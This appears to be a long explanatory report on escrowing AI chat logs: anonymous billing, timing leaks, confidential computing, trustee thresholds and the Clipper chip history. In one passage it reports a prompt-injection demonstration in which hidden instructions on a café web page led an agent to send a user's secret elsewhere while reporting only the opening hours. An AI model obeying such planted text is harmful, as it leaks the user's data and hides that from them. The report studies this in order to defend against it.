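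*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) is a draft, updated in March, and is still a work in progress. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), specifies how services would issue and redeem the tokens.

Both designs solve the billing problem without creating a way to trace honest customers. If a court orders a service using either design to identify the author of a ransom note, the service cannot do so unless the text or network address reveals who wrote it. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model can do. It seems reasonable for a model that recommends restaurants, but harder to defend for an agent that can break into computers.

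### Linking requests by timing and length

Anonymous payment doesn't hide the pattern of requests. Schlesinger and Katz warn that network addresses, the amounts spent and timing can all link a customer's transactions.

In the online discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, a former engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected that a service could link anonymous requests to each other. The service sees each answer's length, the delay before the first word and the total time. These vary with the customer's habits and the type of task, so software could group requests that probably come from the same person. The engineer compared this to tracking people on the anonymity network Tor, where researchers matched traffic with about 96% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how well the method would work on AI requests.

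The evidence for one leak is more direct. AI servers can reuse earlier work when two prompts begin with the same words, so the second answer starts sooner. In vLLM, a popular program for running models, this difference in timing revealed almost perfectly whether two requests shared their first eight tokens (short pieces of text). The developers fixed that flaw in version 0.9.0, but the engineer argued that any server with a shared cache has the same problem unless it takes special precautions.

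The engineer proposed fixed size classes. Customers would choose a maximum answer length of 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and an input length from a similar list, then pay a flat price. If Alice's answer took 300 tokens, she would pay for 512, and the service would pad the answer to look like others in its class. The engineer estimated this would add 20–40% to the cost. Flat prices would also prevent the service from overcharging. Under the original proposal, the service reports the actual cost of each request and refunds the difference, and an anonymous customer can't dispute the figure without revealing who they are.

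Crapis replied with a different solution that leaves answer lengths variable. The customer would keep an encrypted running total instead of collecting separate refunds, and the service could increase the total without reading it. The engineer pointed out that the service would recognize the encrypted total when it came back with the next request, and published a simulation that linked each customer's whole chain of requests this way. Crapis then added a step that changes the total's appearance before each use, and temporarily removed simultaneous requests from the new version. The added step stops the service from linking requests through the encrypted total, but the service can still see the length and sending time of each answer.

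Size classes hide the length, provided enough people use the same class at the same time. Four input and four output classes make 16 combinations. If 3,200 requests arrive in an hour and spread evenly across them, each one looks like about 200 others. But if Alice is the only person who sends very long prompts at 4 a.m., her class identifies her.

Others in the discussion objected that prompts would eventually identify customers, however they paid. One participant answered that hiding the content is a separate problem from hiding the payment, and that isolated hardware could address it.

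Timing and length can also reveal a user whose identity is in escrow. Suppose the billing database shows that Alice used 812 tokens at 2:05:09 p.m., and the log contains only one anonymous record with that length and time. The developer can match the two and identify Alice without asking a trustee. To prevent this, the developer could keep only monthly totals for billing and show only the hour and size class in the readable part of the log. It could put the exact values in the locked part for investigators.

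### Locking only the content

Content escrow encrypts Alice's prompt, the answer and the details of her tool calls, but leaves her account, the time and the model version readable. A detective with an order for Alice's conversations on October 6 can find the right records immediately, and the trustees don't have to open anyone else's. The developer can also send bills and count records as usual.

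The remaining fields can still reveal a lot. If Alice uses the service at 4 a.m. nine nights in a row, staff could infer from the timestamps that she isn't sleeping. If the log includes tool names, an entry for a clinical trial search reveals almost as much as her prompt. A readable safety score is also a problem, because staff would see that software had flagged her as suspicious but couldn't check whether it was right.

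*Agent Flight Recorder* divides its records in roughly this way, leaving tool names and times readable and encrypting the contents of each action with a separate key. An auditor who investigates three actions out of a thousand gets three keys, which can't open the rest. However, the system calculates these keys from a batch key, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains it, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch. An escrow can avoid having a batch key by picking a new random key for every record and locking each key for the trustees.

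### Locking both under different keys

The developer can combine the two by locking Alice's account under an identity key and her conversation under a content key. The content key would also lock the exact time and length, leaving only the model version, the hour and the size class readable. The trustees would hold separate shares for each key, so an order for one key wouldn't unlock the data under the other.

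This lets different people see different parts of the record. A reviewer investigating why an agent broke into a computer could see the agent's actions without the customer's name. Police who already have the text, like the undercover officer in the child-safety case, could ask only for the name, but they would first have to find the record, which is difficult when the text is encrypted. The developer could help by storing searchable fingerprints of prompts, but this would also make reverse-prompt searches easy. A detective with a named suspect would need both keys.

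The extra encryption adds little overhead, but the two locks don't protect Alice equally. Unlocking her identity reveals that she made a particular request, while unlocking her prompt may reveal her illness, her husband and her name. A court should therefore assume that an order for the content will usually identify the author too, and demand at least as much justification for it.

For ordinary chats, early deletion protects innocent users best, and a developer should have a specific reason to keep more. Locking both parts makes the most sense for agents that can spend money or connect to other computers, because their logs may be the only full account of serious damage.

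| Design | What an investigator can recover | What an innocent user risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing or delete early | Account and billing details; text only if the request arrives before deletion | Exposure until deletion; losing a record that could disprove an accusation |
| Lock identity only | The text without any trustee; the name after an opening | Staff, thieves or litigants read the text and recognize the author |
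| Lock content only | A suspect's account, times and models at once; the text of chosen records after an opening | Habits visible under the user's own name; an archive that a later order could open |
| Lock both under different keys | General usage figures at once; the text, the name or both after separate openings | A content opening that also reveals the name; an archive that a later order could open |

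## Keeping the developer from reading the prompts

Encrypting Alice's conversation after the model has answered doesn't protect copies the developer made earlier. If a server writes her prompt to an error file before encrypting the log, the developer's engineers can read that copy without the trustees. Content escrow would still protect her from someone who stole the encrypted log, but not from the developer.

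Messaging apps avoid this problem with end-to-end encryption, which gives the keys only to the sender and the recipient. With a chatbot, the provider is often the recipient. Encrypting a chat in transit would therefore still leave OpenAI with sensitive text that it could give to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Users have to trust the developer not to keep other copies, unless it runs the model on hardware that it can't inspect.

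### One prompt, from the phone to the model and back

The table follows Alice's request for a hotel near the hospital through an ordinary service and through Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. The details of Private Processing come from Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026). The "sealed machine" is a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the server.

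| Place | Ordinary service | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's phone | Readable | Readable, along with the earlier messages in the conversation |
| Network | Encrypted until it reaches the company's servers | Encrypted until it reaches the sealed machine |
| Safety filter | Readable on the company's servers | Readable only inside sealed machines |
| Model | Readable in the memory of the processors | Readable only inside sealed machines |
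| Cache | May outlast the request, to speed up the next answer | Disappears when the request ends |
| Debugging | Error messages and crash reports may quote it | Only types of message approved in advance may leave |
| Web search | The company and the search engine can read the query | The same |
| Stored log and backups | Some staff can read it, and a backup may outlast a deleted chat | No stored conversation |

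Debugging can easily leak text by accident. When a program fails, engineers usually log in to the server, but Meta has disabled such access to its sealed machines. A filter inside each machine lets out only messages that match an approved list. Crash reports omit entries that the software can't identify, because they might contain pieces of a user's text. Meta also limits how often its staff can run some diagnostics, since many small measurements could together reveal something about a conversation.

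Web searches are a deliberate exception. The model writes a query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine without Alice's name. Meta limits the model to five queries per prompt and 100 characters per query. Alice can see the queries and turn off web search. But a short query can still reveal sensitive information, such as "hotels near St. Mary's cancer clinic October 14", and an agent that booked the room would also have to give the hotel her name.

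### How a phone checks a machine it cannot see

Confidential computing protects the text while the model uses it. The processor encrypts the sealed machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server can't access, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's calculations, can join this protected area.

Alice's phone still needs evidence that it has reached such a machine and not an ordinary server. Remote attestation provides this evidence. In Meta's system, which uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, it works roughly as follows:

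1. AMD gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the sealed machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. That software then checks the programs it loads next, and checks that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured.
3. Alice's phone sends the machine a random number. The machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report that covers the software's fingerprint, the new public key and the random number.
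4. The phone checks the signature using AMD's root key, which is built into WhatsApp. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log.
5. The phone and the machine set up an encrypted connection, and only then does the phone send the prompt.

The random number prevents Meta from replaying an old report. Including the public key in the report prevents Meta from placing its own computer between Alice and the sealed machine. Meta could still write software that spies on users, but it would have to record the software's fingerprint in the log, and researchers could ask to see the program.

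Meta might also try to send only Alice to a machine it had tampered with. To prevent this, her phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides her network address from Meta while Meta chooses a machine. An anonymous token shows that she is a real WhatsApp user without identifying her. An attacker would have to compromise the whole system to target Alice.

### Locking the log before it leaves

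A sealed machine could also create the escrowed log:

1. The developer builds the trustees' joint public key into the software, so that the fingerprint covers it.
2. Alice's phone checks the fingerprint before sending her prompt.
3. After answering, the machine encrypts the conversation with a new random key and locks that key with the trustees' public key.
4. The machine signs the encrypted record with a key that its attestation report vouches for.
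5. It deletes the readable text and the random key, and gives the developer only the encrypted record to store.

The trustees should publish their public key themselves. If Alice's phone accepted whatever key the developer supplied, the developer could encrypt the log with its own key, and the records would look the same.

The signature also makes it harder for the developer to pass off an invented conversation as real, because it shows that the program that ran the model also produced the record. The developer could still lose the record or refuse to hand it over. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such hardware does not guarantee availability. The machine could make a later deletion detectable by waiting to answer Alice until someone outside the company confirmed that they had a commitment to the record.

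Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. Shiina and colleagues note that a sealed machine can still send data over the network or write it to a disk, so somebody has to check what the program does. In their demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret, told it not to share the secret, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them by sending the secret to another web address. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours. Their own system at least records such a transfer where the user can find it.

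### What companies have built

Meta announced Incognito Chat on May 13, 2026, in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, and said it would reach WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over the following months. Meta does not save the conversations, and by default the messages also disappear for the user. The October update of Meta's technical paper describes Private Processing as in use in WhatsApp.

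Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its original requirement, set out in *Private Cloud Compute*, is that only the user, and not Apple's staff, may see the data, even while the system is processing it. In June 2026, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Apple was then still phasing in the full protections over a summer preview.

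OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about private services for individual users. OpenAI's customer-held keys and Private Safety Processing are for business customers. A job advertisement, copied on Teal as *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, shows that OpenAI also wants to build private processing and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices. Anthropic's main publication is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles written with the security company Pattern Labs. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), the publication does not include a version that anyone could deploy. In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues still described both companies' work as under way.

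Meta and Apple have shown that sealed machines can serve ordinary consumers, but their services also keep no logs. Apple's original requirements prohibit retaining user data after the answer is returned, even for debugging. A developer could reuse much of this technology for escrow, but it could no longer promise to keep no record of the conversation.

### Releasing a key to software instead of a person

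EigenAI, a service from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, combines a split key with sealed machines for a narrower purpose. It lets people check whether an operator, the company running the model, really gave the answer that the model produced. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe the process:

1. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, the type of GPU and the starting number for the model's random choices.
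2. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and answer with EigenAI's public key, and publishes them with a signed receipt.
3. Anyone who doubts the answer can challenge it within a fixed period.
4. A committee of verifiers starts sealed machines with approved software. The holders of the key shares check each machine's attestation report before sending it their shares.
5. Each machine reconstructs the private key, decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares the two answers byte by byte. It then erases the key.
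6. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee find a match, the operator loses money from a deposit.

This only works if the model gives exactly the same answer twice. By default, it may not, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Alves and colleagues fixed the order and got identical results in all 10,000 test runs on NVIDIA's H100 chips, though answers took about 1.8% longer. Results from an H100 never matched those from the older A100.

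The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an operator gains *G* from a false answer if nobody challenges it and loses a deposit *S* if somebody does. If the chance of a challenge is *p*, its average gain is

(1 − p)·G − p·S

If a cheater stands to gain $1,000 but would instead lose a $9,000 deposit when challenged, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 10%. A developer could post a similar deposit, which it would lose if it were caught falsifying logs.

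In a log escrow, if Alice and the developer disagreed about what the chatbot had told her, the sealed machine could run her recorded request again and report whether the answers matched without showing the text to anyone. This would require the same model and type of GPU, which the developer may have retired by the time the case reaches court. It also wouldn't work for an agent that had searched the web or booked a hotel, because EigenAI doesn't yet keep signed records of what outside tools returned.

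EigenAI's key holders check the software that will use the key, but not the reason for using it. That makes sense when the only result is a yes or no. A trustee who opens a conversation for a detective would have to check the court order too.

EigenAI also reconstructs the whole private key instead of using threshold decryption, so a flaw in one verifier's machine could expose every record encrypted with that key. EigenAI limits the damage by changing keys periodically.

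The design doesn't clearly keep the operator from reading prompts either. Alves and colleagues say in a summary table that the operator never sees readable text, but in their protocol the operator encrypts each request only after running the model on it. The operator can therefore copy every prompt unless it uses a sealed machine, which the protocol doesn't require.

### Where sealed hardware fails

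As Meta acknowledges, researchers have shown that someone who controls the server can sometimes get around the hardware's protections. In a side-channel attack, for example, the attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. AMD says its technology isn't meant to prevent some of these attacks, so Meta has to rely on other defenses.

Large models often need several GPUs, which poses a further problem. On the generation of NVIDIA chips that Meta describes, data is unencrypted both in the GPUs' memory and as it travels between them. Meta argues that the connections are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the connections. Until developers use such chips, Alice also depends on the physical security of the data center, which the developer or its cloud provider controls.

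An attacker who broke into a sealed machine that only creates escrowed logs could read new conversations, but not old ones already encrypted with the trustees' key.

Users must also trust the chip maker. If AMD certified a fake processor, Alice's phone would accept the fake's report. Meta treats an attack that involves its hardware suppliers as out of scope. Apple is more cautious with its system on Google's cloud. It requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, and it keeps a tamper-evident list of all the hardware in that system.

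Most users can't inspect the software themselves. Meta promises to release the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the model and its system prompt (its standing instructions) private. Outsiders could confirm that the program has no hidden copying function but still not know what the model has been told to put in a web search. *OpenPcc* describes Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor a finished program. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's system, including its attestation and logging, but before Meta announced Incognito Chat.

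Privacy also takes extra computing time. Meta's system discards the cache after each request, so the phone has to send the whole conversation every time and the model has to process it again. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each. With a cache, the model processes each token once, for a total of 10,000. Without one, it processes 500, then 1,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 105,000. Single questions would need much less extra processing. An escrow service could keep the cache inside the sealed machine for a few minutes, but readable text would then stay there longer.

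### Computing on text that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption would make sealed machines unnecessary by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. But each multiplication takes much more computation, and a large model needs billions per token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the technique was not ready for AI models at the necessary scale and speed. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the overhead as prohibitive for methods of this kind, which often also divide the calculation among several computers.

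The time it takes to prove that a model ran correctly gives some idea of how slow cryptography is at this scale, though that is a different problem from hiding prompts. Alves and colleagues say that a cryptographic proof of one pass through a large model takes minutes to hours. A model typically needs one pass for every token it writes.

Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise. A sealed machine keeps the prompt, disguises the numbers it derives from it, and sends these to ordinary GPUs for the heaviest calculations. Suppose the machine holds the numbers 5 and 6, the model's secret weights are 3 and 4, and the machine needs 5·3 + 6·4 = 39:

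1. In advance, the machine sends the GPU the pair (1, 2) and gets back 1·3 + 2·4 = 11.
2. It secretly picks the number 7, multiplies the pair by it to get (7, 14), adds this to (5, 6), and sends (12, 20).
3. The GPU returns 12·3 + 20·4 = 116.
4. The machine subtracts 7·11 = 77 and gets 39.

The weights stay hidden from the machine, and the 5 and the 6 stay hidden from the GPU. However, the GPU's owner knows that the disguise is a multiple of (1, 2), so the owner can calculate 2·12 − 20 = 4, which equals 2·5 − 6, and learn something about the original numbers. The full design has the same weakness, because it hides the weights by using fewer public rows than the data has dimensions. In tests, the design reduced the share of tokens that attackers could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%, but a better attack might use the leak.

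### When the developer cannot step in

Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that he plans to burn down his former employer's warehouse on Friday. In an ordinary service, software might flag the conversation, and an employee might read it and call the police. In Incognito Chat, the model can refuse to help him, but no employee can read the conversation. Meta also hides the amount of data that passes between the model and some of its filters, so that its staff can't infer what a filter decided.

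Escrow wouldn't restore that chance to intervene. The conversation would stay in an encrypted archive until somebody had another reason to suspect him. If his sister warned the police on Wednesday, they could ask the trustees to open it, but the trustees would have to respond within two days to prevent the fire. Preventing it without a tip would require the sealed machine to send an alert, which would reveal something about the conversation to whoever received it.

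After the fire, the escrowed record could show whether he had planned it and whether the model had helped. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the second concern, asking who can scrutinize an AI system if the company can't see what users asked. WhatsApp partly addresses this by letting users save reports of the requests they send to Private Processing, with the model's responses and the attestation evidence. That would help a user who wants to complain about bad advice, but an arsonist is unlikely to switch the reports on. If the user has died, the family may have no report to show, whereas an escrowed record would still exist if the developer had kept it.

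## Choosing the key holders and the threshold

A designer choosing the trustees, their number and the threshold has to weigh the risks of delay and theft. The police who got the sister's warning had two days to prevent the fire. If two of three trustees must respond and two are closed for a holiday, nobody can open the conversation in time. A thief could also open everyone's conversations if two trustees are careless with their shares.

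### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose any *t* of *n* trustees can open a record, and each has the same chance *p* of losing control of its share in a given year, whether to a hacker, a bribe or a threat. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least *t* trustees fail is the sum, for every k from t to n, of

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trustees out of n. Take 5% for p, purely as an illustration. With a threshold of two out of three, there are three ways for exactly two trustees to fail and one way for all three to fail:

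3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.73%. The same formula gives the chance that enough trustees can respond to a request. If each is available 95% of the time, p becomes 0.95 and the chance is 99.3%.

| Who must cooperate | Chance that an attacker gets enough shares | Chance that enough holders can respond |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 95% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 99.3% |
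| Three of four | 0.05% | 98.6% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.9% |
| The developer and two of three trustees | 0.04% | 94% |

A key that needs two of three holders is both safer and more available than one kept by a single holder. Requiring every holder is safer still, but it lets any one of them hold up an investigation.

The theft figures cover one year, but a stolen share stays useful until the trustees renew their shares. Over ten years without renewal, each trustee has a 40% chance of having its share stolen at least once, and the chance that at least two of three trustees do is 35%. Using five trustees with a threshold of three lowers this only to 32%. Renewing the original three trustees' shares every year lowers it much further, to 7%, because a thief then needs two shares from the same year.

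Extra trustees can even weaken security if they share a fixed budget. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that the US Congress requested, warned that spreading money over many trustees may make each one easier to break into. If five underfunded trustees each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least three fail is 0.86%, which is higher than the chance that at least two of three well-funded trustees fail.

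### When one event reaches every trustee

The formula multiplies probabilities as if each trustee's failure had nothing to do with the others'. But if all the trustees use the same decryption software, one malicious update could steal every share. Let *c* be the chance of such an event in a year, and P the risk from independent failures. The total risk is

c + (1 − c) · P

If c is 1%, the risk is 1.7% for two of three and 1.1% for three of five. Moving to five trustees then cuts the risk by only about a third, compared with more than four-fifths when c is zero. At that point, it makes more sense to spend money on a second software supplier than on a sixth trustee.

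A bad court order can also cause every trustee to fail, because they all see the same document. If a judge approves an order that is far too broad, or a fraudster forges a convincing one, three law firms that check only the signature and the seal will probably all accept it. It would help if one firm telephoned the court and another compared the order with the list of records to be opened.

Governments are harder to plan for, because a new law could require every trustee in the country to cooperate. If Concordium's law firms were all in Switzerland, a Swiss law could compel all of them. According to *Track me if you can*, the key shares in payment systems tend in practice to go to a few bodies, often state-run, that could collude to restore unrestricted surveillance.

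If opening the logs takes t of n trustees, any common influence on them, such as a country, a software supplier or a cloud provider, should reach at most t − 1 trustees so that it can't force an opening, and at most n − t so that it can't block one. For three of five, both limits are two, so the trustees should be spread over at least three countries. For two of three, both limits are one, so each trustee needs a separate country.

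### Who might hold a share

| Candidate | Reason to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own records and can contest a broad order | Can obstruct an inquiry into its own conduct |
| Police body | Can respond at any hour | Has the same aims, and often the same superiors, as the investigators |
| Court | Can easily confirm that an order is genuine | May have to judge complaints about its own openings |
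| Law firm | Has experience with confidentiality and with challenging orders | Depends on whoever pays it |
| Privacy organisation | Has a strong reason to refuse improper requests | May refuse proper ones, and may have little money for security |
| Regulator | Has technical staff and public duties | May want the logs itself, or answer to a government that does |
| Foreign institution | Is outside the investigators' government | May respond slowly, and has a government of its own |

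Government bodies have some advantages as key holders. The National Research Council noted that a legislature can fund them directly, that they don't need customers to survive, and that voters can replace a government that abuses its power. But American agencies could use sovereign immunity, which protects the state from many lawsuits, to avoid paying for an improper disclosure. A private trustee can offer compensation and insure itself, though the Council warned that a for-profit trustee might cut corners, and that criminals might infiltrate a private trustee or set one up.

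Courts have two drawbacks as key holders, though they seem a natural choice because a judge has to approve the opening anyway. The Council saw a conflict of interest, because the judiciary would have to rule on any accusation that its own staff had misused keys. Courts are also targets for spies. According to Malwarebytes' *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain* (2026), Russian hackers attacked US federal courts in 2025, and the judiciary had to rush to protect files that could expose confidential informants.

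Foreign institutions offer the best protection against a single government, which is also why governments may reject them. In 1995, the FBI wanted key holders for domestic products to be in the United States and not be foreign companies. A NIST draft also ruled out companies that were more than a quarter foreign-owned. The same draft required at least two copies of each key component, kept in separate places, which makes accidental loss less likely but adds a place from which the component could be stolen.

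For an American developer, a sensible group of three might be an office of an American court, a privacy organisation in Canada and a law firm in Germany, each with its own software and hosting. The Canadian and German trustees would need an agreement in advance on which American orders they could accept. Without one, the scheme might protect users well but never allow any logs to be opened.

### Police as trustees

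A police body can hold a share without being able to open anything alone, but this may still undermine the threshold. Suppose the police are one of three trustees, any two can open a record, and the police trustee approves every request from its colleagues. Investigators then need only one of the other two. If each of these has a 5% chance of going along with an improper request, the chance that at least one does is

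1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

That is almost twice the risk with a single independent trustee. If three of five trustees had to agree, the investigators would need two of the remaining four, and the risk would be 1.4%, about twelve times the risk with five independent trustees.

Choosing a key holder from a separate office or agency doesn't solve this problem. In the US government's Clipper scheme, the Treasury Department held half of each key and also had authority to conduct some wiretaps, so the National Research Council pointed out that a Treasury key holder might face a conflict of interest. Everyone in the executive branch also ultimately answers to the president, and the Council noted that past White Houses had tried to use the tax authority to harass political enemies.

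Police can safely hold a share if it is an extra requirement and not one vote among several. For example, an opening could require the police share plus shares from two of three outside trustees. The police share then can't replace a trustee's approval, and the trustees can't open records that no investigator has asked for. The European proposal for a forensic trail on digital identity cards similarly requires the police, a judicial body and a privacy organisation to all take part.

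This arrangement would not suit an audit or a civil lawsuit, in which the police have no role. Opening records for those purposes would need a separate key, because otherwise the police could block it.

### What a developer's veto does

The opening example required key shares from the developer and two of three trustees. Requiring the developer's share protects users if the trustees collude or one government controls them all. With a 1% chance of an event that affects every trustee but not the developer, the risk is 0.09%, compared with 1.7% without the developer's share. The developer also has a commercial reason to object to an order for millions of its customers' conversations, though a court can order it to cooperate if its objections fail.

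The veto is much less helpful when someone is investigating the developer. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, its developer may not want anyone to read the log. The developer could openly refuse to provide its share, claim to have lost it, or go bankrupt. A user who needs the record to prove that a chatbot gave dangerous advice would have the same problem.

Treating the developer as one of four ordinary holders, any three of whom can open a record, avoids most of this. The developer can still open a record with two trustees, but the three trustees can also open one without the developer. The risk of theft rises only from 0.04% to 0.05%, while availability improves from 94% to 98.6%. The trustees would also need a copy of the encrypted records outside the developer's control, because a developer that stores the only copy can block access regardless of how the key is shared.

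If any three of the four key holders can unlock the logs, a government that can compel all three trustees doesn't need the developer. For ordinary conversations, a developer's veto therefore seems worth having if the trustees are all in one country. A three-of-four threshold is better for the logs of agents that can cause serious damage, because the developer's own conduct is likely to be in question.

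### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt to split keys for police access began in 1992, when the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip and agreed to buy many of the phones, which cost over $1,000 each. Blaze worked at AT&T's research laboratories at the time.

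Every chip had a permanent secret key. The government divided it into two parts and gave one to the Commerce Department, through NIST, and one to the Treasury. A wiretap was supposed to work as follows:

1. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that contained its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call.
2. The police intercepted the call and decrypted the outer layer of the block with a key that was the same for all the chips.
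3. They sent the serial number and proof of a court's authorization to both agencies, and each returned its part of the chip's key.
4. They combined the parts, recovered the key for the call and listened to it.

Each digit of the key was 1 where the two parts differed and 0 where they matched. For example, 0110 and 1101 give 1011. Either part alone was useless, because any key was still possible. But once the police had combined the parts, they had the key to every call that the phone had made or would make. Threshold decryption of a single record avoids this because it never gives the investigator a lasting key.

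The rules also gave people little recourse. The National Research Council quotes a Justice Department document saying that failure to follow the procedures for releasing keys would not be grounds for excluding the evidence.

The public reaction was hostile. EPIC, an American privacy group, records that a government advisory board passed two critical resolutions in June 1993 and that over 50,000 people eventually signed a petition against the chip. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. Critics also asked why criminals would choose a phone whose calls the government could decrypt.

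In 1994, Blaze found that users could keep the strong encryption while evading the escrow. The receiving chip tested the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one that was useless to the police. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*, and AT&T remained the only company to develop a full product based on the system.

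In 1996, the American government proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and began calling the idea "key recovery". More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop it, partly because cooperating made it easier to get permission to export encryption. But the European Commission rejected key escrow in 1997, and the American government had given up on it by the end of the decade.

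Historians and participants disagree about the main reason. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the decisive argument came from industry, which said foreign customers would not buy products that the American government could unlock. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, instead emphasized court rulings against the export controls, along with public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, thought the industry argument had won without anyone examining it closely. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey could have been held there.

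Several of Clipper's problems don't apply to AI logs. Users wouldn't have to buy a special chip, the encryption algorithm could be public, and the developer's server would encrypt the records, so a user couldn't send a fake block. But foreign customers would still be a problem. A German hospital may be no happier with three American trustees than with an American developer, and Baker's solution of local key holders would require separate keys for each country.

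### The engineers' case against escrow

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) that the main dangers would remain however the government divided the keys. Any escrow adds a second way to reach the text, and governments wanted to hide that access from the user, who has the strongest reason to notice a mistake. The key holders' staff might abuse their access for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. Splitting a key in half would reduce some of these risks but at least double the cost of holding it.

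They were especially worried about haste. US regulations at the time called for an answer within two hours, day or night. Within that time, a key holder would have to identify the officer, check the court order, confirm the user, data and dates, recover the key, send it securely and record what it had done. Over 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might make such requests. Anyone who stole an officer's digital signing key could use it to send convincing requests for other people's keys.

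Complexity was another objection. Abelson and colleagues noted that most earlier escrow designs, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses, and they thought the field had no experience building secure systems on the scale governments wanted.

When governments again asked for access to encrypted data, many of the same experts returned to the subject. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015), a column with fourteen co-authors, argued that such access would now do more damage. Better-designed systems had begun to delete each key right after use (forward secrecy), so that a later theft would not expose old messages. Escrow would undo this protection. The column also asked which countries should have access. If a British company's app has users in China, it is unclear whether the company must unlock messages for the Chinese police, or who would decide.

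Engineers would normally split such a valuable key or keep it offline, but the column argued that demands for rapid access made both impractical. This objection to escrow is strong for live wiretaps but weaker for logs, because an auditor or detective reconstructing last month's events can usually wait a few days. If a designer promises answers within two hours in emergencies, the objection applies again, because the trustees would need staff on call and key shares on networked machines.

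A log escrow would also be smaller. It might involve a few developers and five trustees, whereas Abelson and colleagues imagined thousands of products and key holders. But their point about forged requests applies in full, because a trustee in another country is unlikely to know the officer who signs a request.

### Break-ins at lawful-access systems

Telephone companies in the United States must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. On November 13, 2024, the FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies. The agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

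The campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, is good evidence that spies want the access built for police. It is often cited as proof that such access will let spies in too, but the wiretap systems were just one of several targets, according to a senior FBI official in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers eventually breached nearly all the major American telephone companies, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Companies with security that poor would probably have lost customer data even without any wiretap systems.

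Security didn't necessarily improve afterward. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the companies, adopted safeguards in response to the hacks and later rolled them back. The bill that two senators introduced in September 2026 would create only voluntary standards.

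Intruders have also breached the FBI's own systems. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders got around the FBI's security controls by using the infrastructure of a supplier, a commercial internet provider.

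None of these reports describes a system with a split key, so they don't show that splitting fails. They could support it, since a thief who broke into one trustee would get one share of the key and no conversations. But the FBI case shows what can happen after trustees open a log, because the readable text is then on an investigator's computer, however carefully the five trustees guard their shares.

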